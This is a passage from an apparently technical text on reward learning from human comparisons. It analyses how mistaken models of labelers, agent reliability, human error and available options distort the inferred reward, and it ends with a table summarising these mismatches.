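When 50% of the agent's actions are random, the policy learned from a labeler who knows this gets a return of −7.36, while the policy learned from one who assumes a perfect agent gets −8.45. The second labeler prefers routes near the cliffs, so the agent often falls off.

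The pattern has exceptions. When 10% of actions are random, assuming that none are gives a return of 3.11, about twice the return from the correct belief. When 50% are random, assuming 10% gives the lowest return, even though assuming none is less accurate. These differences are much larger than the reported margins of error, so a more accurate belief doesn't reliably lead to a better policy.

The table also suggests assuming a perfect agent by default when labelers don't know how reliable the agent is. This assumption averages −0.4 over the four columns, while the other beliefs average between −2.1 and −2.8. A developer could reasonably keep the regret model in this task unless there was good evidence that the agent makes many mistakes. In a task where a single fall is penalized more heavily, a different model could easily be the better choice.

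### Wrong assumptions about errors and options

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters whether small mistakes in the model cause only small mistakes in the learned reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* for demonstrations, in which the learner watches a person act. They reach two conclusions that at first seem to conflict.

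An arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Suppose a person sets a slider to exactly 0.5. The true model of this person could have an extremely narrow spike at 0.5 that appears only under a reward very different from the one the learner would infer. The spike hardly changes the overall distribution, but it changes which reward best explains this one observation. Hong and colleagues show how to construct such a case for any dataset with continuous actions, but they consider it unlikely in practice because the model's errors would have to coincide with the observed actions.

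The second conclusion is a guarantee under an extra assumption. The log probability of each action must curve downward, by at least a constant c, as the reward parameters change. Then

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true and assumed models.

The divergence is Kullback–Leibler, the extra log loss from using the wrong model with the true reward. Halving it halves the bound. In simulations with false beliefs about how the world works or with short-sighted planning, the error in the reward shrank as the divergence fell. The same happened in a lunar landing game with a model based on ten people's play.

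Comparisons can't produce a narrow spike, because there are only two possible answers, but they can still make c very small. If the labeler is logistic and the only unknown is the gap between two clips, the curvature c is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when people split evenly and about 0.01 when 99% agree, so the factor 2/c rises from 8 to about 200. For example, mistaking 99% agreement for 99.9% changes the inferred gap from 4.6 to 6.9. Pairs on which labelers sometimes disagree are therefore safer for estimating the size of a difference.

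The guarantee also covers only the reward parameters. Hong and colleagues note that in some environments a small error in the reward causes a large loss of performance, as it does in the stepping stone.

Systematic biases can be too large for such a guarantee to help. Chan and colleagues simulated people with a range of biases and found that treating them as noisy-rational could be worse than learning nothing from them. In some of their tasks, which had 64 possible reward functions, a learner that ignores the person's behavior and considers all 64 equally likely has a log loss of 4.16. A learner with the wrong model can have a higher loss because it becomes confident in a wrong answer. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its exact strength did better than one that assumed noisy rationality, which suggests that a rough correction is worthwhile.

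A robot can also be wrong about which options a person had. If someone takes the long way around a garden because the gate is locked, a robot that thinks the gate was open may conclude that the person dislikes the garden. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, find that some mistakes about the available options make no difference on average, while others lead a robot to believe the opposite of the truth. This is less of a problem when a labeler compares two clips, because both options are on the screen. The problem can return if labelers judge by regret, which compares each action with whatever else they think the agent could have done.

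### Mismatches and their effects

| Mismatch | Effect on the learned policy | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler uses regret, learner assumes partial return, estimates are exact | None | The environment stays the same, and waiting is not free |
| The same, with estimation errors | Agent may avoid ending the episode, or end it too soon | Episodes vary in length |
| Wrong choice among partial return, regret and accurate bootstrapped return | None | Both clips are single responses to the same prompt, and nothing follows |
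| Learner assumes partial return and no clip ends early | Can be worse than random | Episodes vary in length |
| Labeler uses partial return, learner assumes regret | Agent chooses immediate reward and ignores where it leads | Actions have delayed costs or benefits |
| Labeler uses bootstrapped return, learner assumes partial return | Agent may stay at a stepping stone forever | Goals are hard to revisit, stepping stones are easy to stay at |
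| Labeler uses regret with false beliefs about the environment | Agent does what would be best if the beliefs were true | The beliefs affect which action looks best |
| Labeler misjudges the agent's ability | Agent takes too many risks or too few | The best route depends on how often the agent makes mistakes |
| Error model is slightly wrong | Usually a small error in the reward, occasionally a large one | The bound requires enough curvature |
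| Learner treats a systematic bias as random error | Can be worse than learning nothing | Shown in simulated demonstrations |
| Learner is wrong about the available options | Ranges from none to a reversed preference | Depends on which options the learner wrongly includes or leaves out |
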